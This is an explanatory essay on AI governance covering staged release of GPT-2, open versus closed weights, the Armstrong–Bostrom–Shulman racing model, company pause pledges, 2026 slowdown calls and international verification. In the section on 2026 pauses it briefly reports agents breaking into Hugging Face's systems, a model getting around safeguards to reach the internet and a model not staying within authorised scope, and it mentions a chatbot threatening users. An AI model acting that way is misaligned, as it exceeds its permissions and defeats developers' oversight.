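Bostrom was mostly concerned with a distant race. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and their co-authors were concerned with misuse over the next few years, and they looked for methods that other fields already used. Computer-security researchers who find a flaw in a program often wait for its maker to repair it before they publish the details. The co-authors asked whether AI researchers should sometimes delay or withhold results in the same way, and suggested several arrangements for study:

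- Researchers could assess the risks of a result before publishing it, at least in areas such as digital security.
- A company could let customers use a system on its own computers without giving them the technical details. This would spread the benefits widely while making abuse harder.
- Developers could share some results only with organisations that had good information security and adhered to suitable ethical standards.

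The co-authors did not recommend any of these outright. They asked whether risk assessment would be premature while people rarely used AI in critical systems, and whether central access would remain viable as more people could afford to build AI systems themselves. They also doubted that limiting the spread of code would be enough, because some people would not comply and well-funded attackers could steal what they wanted. They expected restrictions, combined with other defences, to work better against less capable attackers.

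They foresaw that developers might cite misuse to justify secrecy when their real motive was to stay ahead of competitors. They therefore wanted anyone who kept work secret to explain why publicly, so that outsiders could judge the reasons. A year later, OpenAI initially withheld the full version of GPT-2 because of concerns about misuse.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, which was impressive at the time. According to *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI withheld the trained model because of concerns about malicious applications. It released a much smaller version instead and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure.

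*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI released GPT-2 in four versions over nine months, from the smallest to the largest. OpenAI worried that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abusive posts on social media. Brundage had by then joined OpenAI, where most of his co-authors also worked.

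| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The announcement and its reasons for withholding the larger versions |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, to help researchers detect machine-written text and study bias |
| August | 774 million | A first report on misuse, detection and bias |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report |

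Larger models generally wrote coherent text more reliably, so OpenAI expected them to be more useful to people who wanted to misuse them. It released the smaller ones first so that it could look for misuse before deciding what to do with the next. It also hoped this would give researchers time to develop defences and the public time to become a little more suspicious of what they read.

OpenAI also gave some outside researchers early access to the larger versions, in some cases under a legal agreement that it had to negotiate with each institution. Researchers at Cornell studied how easily machine-written disinformation deceives people and found diminishing returns as models grew larger. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute examined how extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting the model's output, and the University of Oregon studied its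 biases. OpenAI published a generic version of the agreement for other developers to use.

The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academics who worked on language had reacted largely negatively. Some thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract media attention. Packt Hub, a technology news site, collected similar complaints from Twitter. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing other scientists. Mark Riedl, another AI researcher, said that secrecy inflated the model's reputation and prevented anyone from replicating it.

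Others defended the decision. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. Several developers followed OpenAI's example. The team that built GROVER, a similar model for writing and detecting fake news, withheld its larger versions, and the AI company Hugging Face chose not to release some of its models.

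Students soon built their own versions of GPT-2 despite the restriction. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, at Brown University, published a similar model in August 2019, partly to show that they could. This was six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and about three months before it released the largest version. By then Solaiman and colleagues accepted that further secrecy would achieve little, because OpenAI had described the model and released smaller versions, and motivated people could replicate the rest.

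OpenAI found little misuse of GPT-2. It monitored online forums where people had previously organised disinformation or hate campaigns, and saw some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing but no sign of anyone writing the necessary code. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and the participants did not seem to understand the technology well. OpenAI knew much less about governments and sophisticated criminals because they are hard to observe. Several governments had experimented with language models, though not necessarily for harmful purposes.

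The finding does not show whether withholding GPT-2 was wise. The delay may have discouraged some abusers, but more likely GPT-2 was not good enough to be worth abusing, since people still had to supervise it closely to get convincing messages consistently. If so, the critics were right that OpenAI overestimated the immediate danger, and OpenAI gave up little to learn how a cautious release might work. It also learned that it could not find out how close other laboratories were to copying the model. One developer's decision to withhold a model has little effect if another is about to publish a similar one, so Solaiman and colleagues recommended that laboratories tell one another more about unpublished work.

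### From papers to weights

OpenAI adopted one of the arrangements from the 2018 report when it offered GPT-3 to customers in June 2020. Customers sent text to OpenAI's computers and received the model's reply, but did not get a copy of the model. A company that offers a model this way can watch for abuse, block particular customers and improve its safeguards after release.

The developer loses those powers if it publishes the model's weights, the values of all its parameters after training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on private machines and retrain it to answer requests it originally refused. The developer cannot take the weights back. From around 2023, most arguments about openness were therefore about open weights, and arguments about research papers became less prominent.

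In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's GPT-2 report, described staged release as one of several options between complete secrecy and complete openness. Staged release only works if nobody leaks the model in the meantime. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them after twelve days. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to its language model LLaMA, and the weights appeared online about a week later. Meta published the weights of the next version itself.

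Developers began restricting releases again in 2026, for a more concrete reason than fake news. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to selected organisations, many of which build or maintain widely used software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September but, according to Axios, reserved the most powerful cyber features for a small group of testers. Both companies were applying policies that tie restrictions to what a model can do.

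Anthropic and OpenAI also choose for themselves who gets early access, as OpenAI did in 2019. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), by researchers at Stanford, objected to this arrangement and proposed that a neutral board or federal auditors choose instead. Auditors who depend on a company for access might hesitate to publish unflattering results, and a company might overlook uses that do not interest it. The objection is stronger for Mythos Preview than it was for GPT-2, because organisations with early access can protect their own software first. A small hospital or a foreign government outside the group has to rely on its suppliers having access.

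### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training compute, citing both safety and competition. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at that point. His candid explanation described something close to what the 2018 report had warned about. Details of how to train a model efficiently are valuable to competitors, whether or not criminals could use them.

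The two motives lead to different kinds of secrecy. A developer worried about misuse should restrict dangerous abilities, but it has good reason to publish its safety methods and test results, as Bostrom recommended. Leading companies publish long reports on how they test their models but say little about how they build them. This fits either motive, because publishing safety research usually costs a company little. Decisions that cost a company money are better evidence of its motives. Anthropic presumably gave up revenue by not selling Mythos Preview to everyone, although the restriction also brought it publicity and important customers.

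Outsiders would learn more if they could see how companies decide what to withhold. OpenAI (2025) reported that a committee of its board, set up in May 2024, could delay a major release until safety concerns were resolved. This power checks commercial pressure only if the committee is willing to use it, and the public relies on the company to disclose whether it has.

Commercial and safety motives sometimes support the same decision. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to collect large numbers of Claude's answers and train their own models on them. Preventing this protects Anthropic's business and may also keep dangerous abilities from spreading to models without the same safeguards. A company in this position does not need to decide which motive it is acting on, and outsiders cannot tell which one it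 is.

### How long withholding works

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind the leaders on cyber tasks. These lags are similar to the six months students took to publish a copy of GPT-2. If the institute's figures applied to Mythos Preview, Chinese models with similar cyber abilities would appear between August and November 2026.

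The figures cover models that developers have released or let others test. Companies often use a model internally for some time before that, so the real gap between the best private model and the best public one may be greater. Test scores may also overstate the ability of a model whose developer trained it with those tests in mind. But an attacker needs only a model good enough to cause the harm, not the best one.

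Delaying publication by a few months helps if defenders can use the time. A software company can write and distribute a fix in that time, though many of its customers will be slow to install it. The same delay helps much less against a new pathogen, because developing and manufacturing a vaccine and vaccinating a population take far longer. In a 2020 paper that grew out of work on scientific publishing listed in GovAI's 2019 report, Toby Shevlane and Dafoe argued that publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, because the software's maker can fix it. They argued that AI researchers should not assume the same about their own results, because many of the weaknesses that AI exploits are in people and institutions, which can't be patched.

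The short gap also counts against Bostrom's expectation that closed development would leave the leader more room to slow down for safety. The leading American companies have kept their most important models and methods secret for years, and competitors are still only months behind. His paper already gave some of the reasons, such as researchers who change employers and take their ideas with them. Secrecy still makes some difference, because the gap would be zero if the leaders published their weights. But a lead of four months would not have covered the six months of safety work in his example.

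### The case for open weights

Defenders of open weights can accept that some people will misuse the models. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that the relevant quantity is marginal risk, meaning how much more harm people can do with an open model than with closed models, search engines and other tools they already have. For example, a model adds very little risk by explaining something already on the first page of a web search. They reviewed studies of several kinds of misuse and found that most had not measured marginal risk properly.

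The short gap between restricted models and comparable public ones strengthens the case for open release. If a comparable model will be public within months, a restriction protects people only for those months, while shutting out everyone the developer did not choose. Independent scientists cannot fully examine a model they can reach only through a company's servers, and the company may change or withdraw it during their work. Many defenders of computer systems do not work for the large organisations that get early access. With open weights, a hospital can keep patients' records on its own machines, and people who speak a language with few written texts can adapt a model even if no company would profit from doing so. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* gives open models such as BERT, which can apply what they learn in one language to another, as an example of this benefit.

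Withholding models can also concentrate power, a problem that worried Krakovna's contemporaries in 2016. If only three or four companies can inspect and change the most capable systems, everyone else has to trust those companies and their governments indefinitely. An open model lets other people check the companies' claims and gives customers an alternative. The argument that closed models are easier to monitor doesn't satisfy people who think concentrated control is as dangerous as misuse, because the monitoring is part of what worries them.

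The main weakness of this case is that publication cannot be undone. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can restrict it the next day, but it cannot recall weights it has published. The claim that a comparable model will soon be public anyway is also partly circular. It is true largely because some developers choose to publish weights, and if they all stopped at some level of danger, comparable models would take longer to become public. Whether they would all stop depends on agreements between rivals.

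OpenAI's release of its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025 suggests a compromise. Before publishing them, OpenAI retrained the larger one to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and cybersecurity, as a malicious user might, and concluded that even this version fell short of its threshold for high risk. This kind of test measures roughly what Kapoor and colleagues asked for. It supports publishing models somewhat behind the frontier, but not the first model that can do something dangerous. The published gpt-oss models could not do what made Anthropic restrict Mythos Preview.

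### What states have done

Dafoe expected that governments might one day close AI research for national security reasons. They have intervened often since 2025, but mostly without stopping anyone from publishing.

The Biden administration came closest, with its short-lived rule on exporting chips and the weights of closed models. The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, since there is little point in restricting a model when a better one is free to download. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to release open models, partly so that other countries would build on American systems instead of Chinese ones.

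The European Union also treats openness as a benefit, within limits. The AI Act exempts developers from some documentation duties if they publish a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence, along with its weights and other information, unless the model poses systemic risk. From August 2026, the Act also lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission could use this power effectively against a model on a company's servers. It could also order a developer to stop distributing open weights, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

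China has encouraged its companies to publish open models but has been more protective of the people who make them. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly out of concern that they might reveal confidential information. Bostrom had identified the risk of leaks through people, which rules about papers and weights do not cover.

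The United States and the United Kingdom have institutes that test some models before release, under voluntary agreements with the developers. The US government has applied its strongest pressure over limits on how models are used. In February 2026 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let the military use its models without the company's limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, and then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. Dafoe had asked what tools a state could use to control AI companies and how the companies would respond, but he had mainly imagined a state that wanted to keep AI from spreading, not one that wanted a company to remove its limits.

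## Racing: whether competition makes developers neglect safety

A developer that keeps its methods secret may gain a few months on its rivals, which it can spend on safety work or on getting further ahead. The field's founders feared that competition would push developers to get further ahead. They had a mathematical model of how this could happen, and there are now many examples of company and government behavior to compare with it.

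### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

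The maximum skill level, µ, determines how much skill counts compared with recklessness. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions. That point seldom changes who wins if µ is 10, but if µ is 0.5, it can let the least skilled team overtake a careful rival with the highest skill.

Teams may also care who wins. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds safe AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues called e enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

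They then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. Teams might reach it gradually, each reducing its precautions a little in response to the others. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the actual state of AI research, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain equals the cost when

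s = µ / (e × n)

and if this comes to more than 1, every team takes complete precautions.

If each team knows its own capability x but not the others', weaker teams take bigger risks. Each team chooses a safety level of s = x / (e(n − 1) + 1), again capped at 1.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, ∆. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up would have to be less safe by more than ∆, so its payoff would be just under s − ∆. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). The leader can add precautions without being overtaken until these two payoffs are equal, at s = ∆ / e.

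### What the model predicts

If five teams race with µ = 2 and e = 1, and nobody knows any team's capability, each team chooses s = 2 / (1 × 5) = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. With two teams, s = 2 / (1 × 2) = 1, so the chance of disaster is zero.

When teams have more information, the chance of disaster is an average over the capabilities they might turn out to have. If each team knows only its own, and µ is no more than e(n − 1) + 1, the chance is

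1 − µn / ((n + 1)(e(n − 1) + 1))

For five teams this is 1 − 10/30, or 67%. If all the capabilities are public, and µ is at least e, the chance is

1 − µ / (e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)^(n+1) / (e(n + 1)µ^n)

which for five teams is 1 − 1/3 + 1/192, also about 67%. The table gives the results of the same formulas for other cases, all with µ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
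|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity between them make a disaster more likely. More surprisingly, so does information about the teams' relative positions, because a team that learns it is behind has a reason to take risks, and a leader that learns its lead is small has a reason to hurry.

However, adding teams can make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams take risks with safety and the best of many teams is unlikely to be weak. With enmity at 0.5 and µ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Public information can also be safer than private information when skill and enmity both matter little. Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust, sharing technology and merging teams. They also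 suggested that teams might keep their capabilities secret in some situations, though they admitted secrecy makes trust harder to build.

These results rest on strong assumptions. The race has one prize and one finish, and each team chooses its precautions once. Teams cannot make agreements, check whether rivals keep them, or retaliate. All teams feel the same enmity towards one another, and the welfare of everyone outside the race is not counted. The most important assumption, that precautions always slow a team down, is sometimes false. For example, training models on people's judgements of their answers began largely as safety research, and it helped make ChatGPT a useful product.

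Later models relax some of these assumptions. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI, from a pause to full speed, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. The firms can respond to each other. When the risk of disaster is intermediate, racing is an equilibrium, and so is developing only as fast as safety knowledge advances. Higher risk, faster safety progress and more patient firms favour keeping pace with safety. But the racing equilibrium remains even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI, so two firms could still race because each expects the other to.

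Information may also help once firms can respond to each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds, in a model of this kind, that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. This reverses the advice to prefer ignorance, which applies when rivals have no way to cooperate and knowing who is ahead encourages them to gamble. Rivals trying to keep an agreement each need to know that the other is not secretly speeding up.

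### What Dafoe wanted to know

Dafoe, who cited the 2013 model, defined a technology race by its large gains from relative advantage. He thought safety might require little more than great caution before deploying advanced AI, and that a race would discourage that caution. In his agenda, he asked under what conditions races are most dangerous.

Dafoe called the proposition that a smaller lead makes a race more dangerous plausible and important, and asked whether it was robust. It holds in the 2013 model when capabilities are public, because the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity (s = ∆ / e). With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader takes 30% of full precautions and runs a 70% risk of disaster. But Dafoe also cited an economic model by Johannes Hörner in which competition is most intense when the racers are far apart. The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe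 Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that a player's position matters as well as the size of the gap. An experimental game is weak evidence about companies, but it suggests watching the developers that are behind at least as closely as the leader.

Dafoe also asked whether a team could stay ahead by keeping its research secret, and how confident it could be about its rivals' performance. The few months' lead that secrecy has provided is of little use for safety work if the leading team does not know it has that lead.

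Finally, Dafoe asked what might spark or speed up a race, such as a "Sputnik moment" for the public or a warning letter to leaders, like the one Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein sent Franklin Roosevelt about nuclear weapons. In his account, American intelligence agencies already knew about Soviet progress when Sputnik went up in 1957, and the Eisenhower administration tried to persuade the public that the satellite was not significant. Public alarm still redirected American technology policy within months and led to the creation of the research agency now called DARPA. In 2018, Dafoe thought the nearest equivalent in AI was DeepMind's AlphaGo, mostly for people in East Asian countries where Go has high status.

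### Whether talk of a race causes one

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) separated the risks of an actual race from the risks of describing AI development as a race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh worried that the description could help bring about a race, because a government that believes its rival is racing will speed up, giving the rival a real reason to do the same. In terms of the 2013 model, race talk raises enmity by persuading each side that the other's success would be a disaster. They asked what researchers should do about this and suggested describing AI development in ways that encourage collaboration. Dafoe cited their paper and asked how far policymakers already thought in terms of a race.

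*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people who favour racing overestimate the gains from winning and overlook how much their own country's racing makes the other side race. These people assume that governments are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. If the paper is right, restraint may be in a country's own interest.

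American politicians in both parties now use the race language that worried Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican saying that the United States was in an arms race with China, and a May 2025 Senate hearing at which the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating or winning against China. According to Lawfare, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan begins with the statement that the country is in a race for global dominance, and Vice President JD Vance warned that pausing for safety could leave Americans enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went furthest, saying that "speed wins" in military AI and that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". He was openly accepting the tradeoff that Armstrong and colleagues described, less safety in exchange for a better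 chance of winning.

It is less clear whether China is in the same race. China's government announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to take the lead in core AI technologies. But Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that AI+, China's main national plan for the technology, is about spreading AI through industry and does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. The government has also not gathered the country's computing power into one project, as a state-led attempt to build AGI would require. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, and that an official later concluded the claim was a sales pitch.

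Transformer's article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it is not an independent test of his 2018 warning. But its facts about Chinese plans are easy to check, and they suggest that race talk has so far changed American policy more than Chinese policy. Opponents of California's SB 1047, for instance, warned voters in 2024 that the bill would let China take the lead. In China, the clearest effect Transformer reports is on debate. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said the Action Plan made it very hard for people there to argue for safety guardrails. The warning may still come true in China, but race talk has not yet produced the national race to general AI that many Americans describe.

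### DeepSeek as a Sputnik moment

DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, and the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". Dafoe had picked the right kind of event, but whereas Eisenhower's officials had tried to calm the public after Sputnik, Trump's used the alarm over R1 to justify what they were already doing. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that R1 showed Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order. R1 cannot have been the reason for the revocation, because Trump revoked the order on the day DeepSeek released the model.

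R1 had a clearer effect on companies. Altman praised it, said it was invigorating to have a new competitor, and announced that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its safeguards for dangerous abilities, allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such adjustment publicly and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The Financial Times reported that month that some testers had only days to check OpenAI's new models, compared with months for GPT-4.

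The provision is direct evidence that OpenAI expected its precautions to depend on its rivals' behaviour, as teams' precautions do in the model. But none of this proves that DeepSeek made OpenAI less careful, because OpenAI had other competitors, shorter tests can be better, and a company can release a finished model sooner without skipping anything important.

### Promises to stop

Two companies had promised in advance to resist this pressure. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage of general AI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions, so it promised to help a safety-conscious rival with compatible values instead of competing with it. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

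In the 2013 model, a promise like this would lower enmity and reduce the number of teams, and both changes usually make the race safer. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is close enough and has compatible values. A company can almost always find a reason to doubt a competitor's values, and OpenAI has never announced that anyone met the condition. Instead, the race gained another strong team in 2021, when some of OpenAI's senior staff left, partly because they disagreed about safety, and founded Anthropic.

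Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The pledge made an exception for an emergency in which a reckless rival was close to causing a catastrophe. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely fits the model, because Anthropic replaced a fixed safety standard with one that depends on its lead, as the leading team's does when s = ∆ / e.

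One defense of Anthropic's change is that if a careful company stops while careless ones carry on, the careless ones will build the most capable models, and the pause may make the world less safe. But any company can make this argument, including a careless one. The change also makes the value of the promise depend on how Anthropic judges its own lead, when the leading companies are closely matched and keep their best models private.

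### The calls to slow down in 2026

Later that year, *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a letter signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies, described the same trap, in which every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, so that a slowdown would be possible if needed, but they did not ask for a pause.

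On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for the industry to coordinate on a slower pace. The four biggest laboratories endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Altman agreed, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg was less persuaded and implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) wrote that the companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked, but that competition at home and abroad, the desire for profit, and opposition from Trump stood in the way.

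A company can sincerely ask the government to impose a limit that it could impose on itself, as the 2013 model illustrates. In the example with five teams and no information, each team has a one-in-five chance of winning and a 40% chance that its AI will then be safe, so its expected payoff is 0.08. If all five took complete precautions, each could expect 0.2. But if the others did, any single team would gain by reducing its own precautions. Each team would therefore vote for a binding rule even though it would not take complete precautions on its own.

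The model does not explain why companies sometimes slowed down alone. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had suspended some of its training for two weeks in August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI said this pause hurt it competitively. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

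The model leaves out warnings of this kind, since its only disaster comes at the end of the race. Real developers see smaller failures first, which can change their view of the risk or make them fear lawsuits and regulators. An AI model that exceeds its authority is also a bad product. OpenAI's pauses therefore show that a developer in a close race will stop after an alarming incident, but they are weaker evidence about whether it would stop before one.

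Anthropic's behaviour in November is a better test. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for part of the delay. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public eleven days earlier, so it had new shareholders who might object. Nine months earlier, it had also given up its pledge to pause. Its decision to pause anyway counts against the idea that competition leaves developers no choice.

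Anthropic's waiting period fits the model better. The company adopted a policy of waiting 14 days after training a frontier model before using it to improve later ones. For a law that would bind every developer, Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The difference roughly indicates how much caution the company thought it could exercise alone. On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and common standards so that companies that take longer over testing do not lose out to faster ones.

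Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, while businesses that make many small custom models cannot. If he is right, calls for a slowdown are poor evidence that companies feel trapped, because those companies would benefit from the rules. His argument has a harder time explaining the delays, since they burden the company that makes them and none of its smaller competitors. But a six-week delay is also a small sacrifice compared with the advantage a favourable law could bring. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Axios found no new laws and no real enforcement.

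### Companies and states

Dafoe discussed races under international security and mostly had countries in mind. He feared that governments would compete for AI as they had for nuclear weapons. So far, companies have driven the competition. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 alarmed Google, and in February 2023 Google and Microsoft announced competing chatbots within a day of each other. Within two weeks, Microsoft had to limit the length of conversations with its chatbot because it had made threats and declarations of love to users. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the actual race to general AI is mainly between companies based in the United States.

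Early work on AI races also covered companies. Dafoe's introduction mentions firms as well as countries, and the 2013 model is about teams of any kind. The Asilomar principle on races is addressed to "teams developing AI systems", and *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) applied it to companies. OpenAI's promise in its Charter concerned rival projects. The emphasis on states comes mainly from Dafoe's agenda and the defence analysts he drew on.

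The agendas described the role of states less well. Governments compete over chip export controls, but neither Washington nor Beijing runs a project to build general AI. American officials have used rivalry with China as a reason not to restrain American companies, whose main competitors are one another. Dafoe came close to this when he asked what difference it would make if the leading team were "closely supported by a state", but he was wondering whether that support would help the team keep its lead. In 2026, state support also meant that the government most able to limit the race was reluctant to do so when the leading companies asked.

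## Agreements between rivals and how to check that they are kept

Real rivals can make agreements, unlike the teams in the 2013 racing model, and Dafoe wrote a section of his agenda on how they might avoid a race or end one. He ordered the forms of cooperation by how formal they are. Norms are shared understandings about which actions are unacceptable and how others will respond to them. They can arise without a signed agreement, but they tend to be crude. Treaties and other diplomatic agreements spell out what counts as compliance. Institutions such as the World Trade Organization have permanent staff who settle unclear cases, check compliance and sometimes enforce it. Dafoe observed that cooperation between countries often starts with norms, moves on to weak treaties between a few countries, and only later produces institutions.

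### When rivals cooperate

Dafoe conjectured that countries are more likely to cooperate over transformative AI under six conditions:

1. Both sides see a strong interest in an agreement, because they expect great harm without one or great gains from it, and little benefit from acting alone.
2. They otherwise trust each other.
3. They agree on what the agreement should look like, which is easier if it is simple, appealing and stable.
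4. Everyone can check compliance easily, publicly and quickly.
5. A side that keeps its word risks little if the other cheats, for instance because cheating takes a long time to pay off.
6. Neither side has much else to gain from cheating.

He thought AI compared badly with other fields on the last four. He did not explain why in detail, but the reasons are fairly clear. Experts disagree about which AI systems are dangerous, so it is hard to say what an agreement should forbid. Outsiders cannot see what a data centre is computing. A country that secretly broke an agreement might gain an important advantage within months, and would be tempted to try because the same systems bring commercial and military benefits.

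He was more hopeful about the other two. Both sides might come to believe that an unrestricted race could end in extinction, which would give them an unusually strong interest in an agreement. He also thought China and the West got on better than the rivals in earlier arms races.

That was a fair comparison with the Cold War. The United States and China traded more than $600 billion worth of goods in 2018, while American trade with the Soviet Union was always small. But relations were already getting worse. The Trump administration had begun to put tariffs on Chinese goods seven weeks before the date on Dafoe's text, which mentions the trade war a few pages earlier. The chip controls of 2022 did more damage. By late 2026 the picture was mixed. Trump and Xi had met three times that year, and *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper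 Global Times, listed several rounds of talks between the two armed forces. But *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) described continuing mistrust and accusations of AI theft.

Trust may matter less than Dafoe's list suggests. One of his precedents was the arms control that led to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against nuclear missiles. The two governments did not trust each other, but they could sign because each could photograph the other's missile sites from space, and the treaty barred them from interfering with this monitoring. Photographs of data centres would not reveal cheating on an AI agreement, so rivals need another way to check. Dafoe thought inventors might find one, and he urged researchers to start looking.

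### Four kinds of international body

Dafoe also asked whether a third party could do the checking. He described four possible bodies, from the weakest to the strongest:

- **A safety agency** would write standards. He thought this was feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing, because rivals have to know what counts as compliance before anyone can check it.
- **An inspectorate** would also check whether countries complied, rule on violations and authorise other countries to impose sanctions. His models were the WTO and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.
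- **An enforcer** would have enough power of its own to make countries comply.
- **A development authority** would control the technology itself. It would have a monopoly on the most strategically important AI, and no great power would control it.

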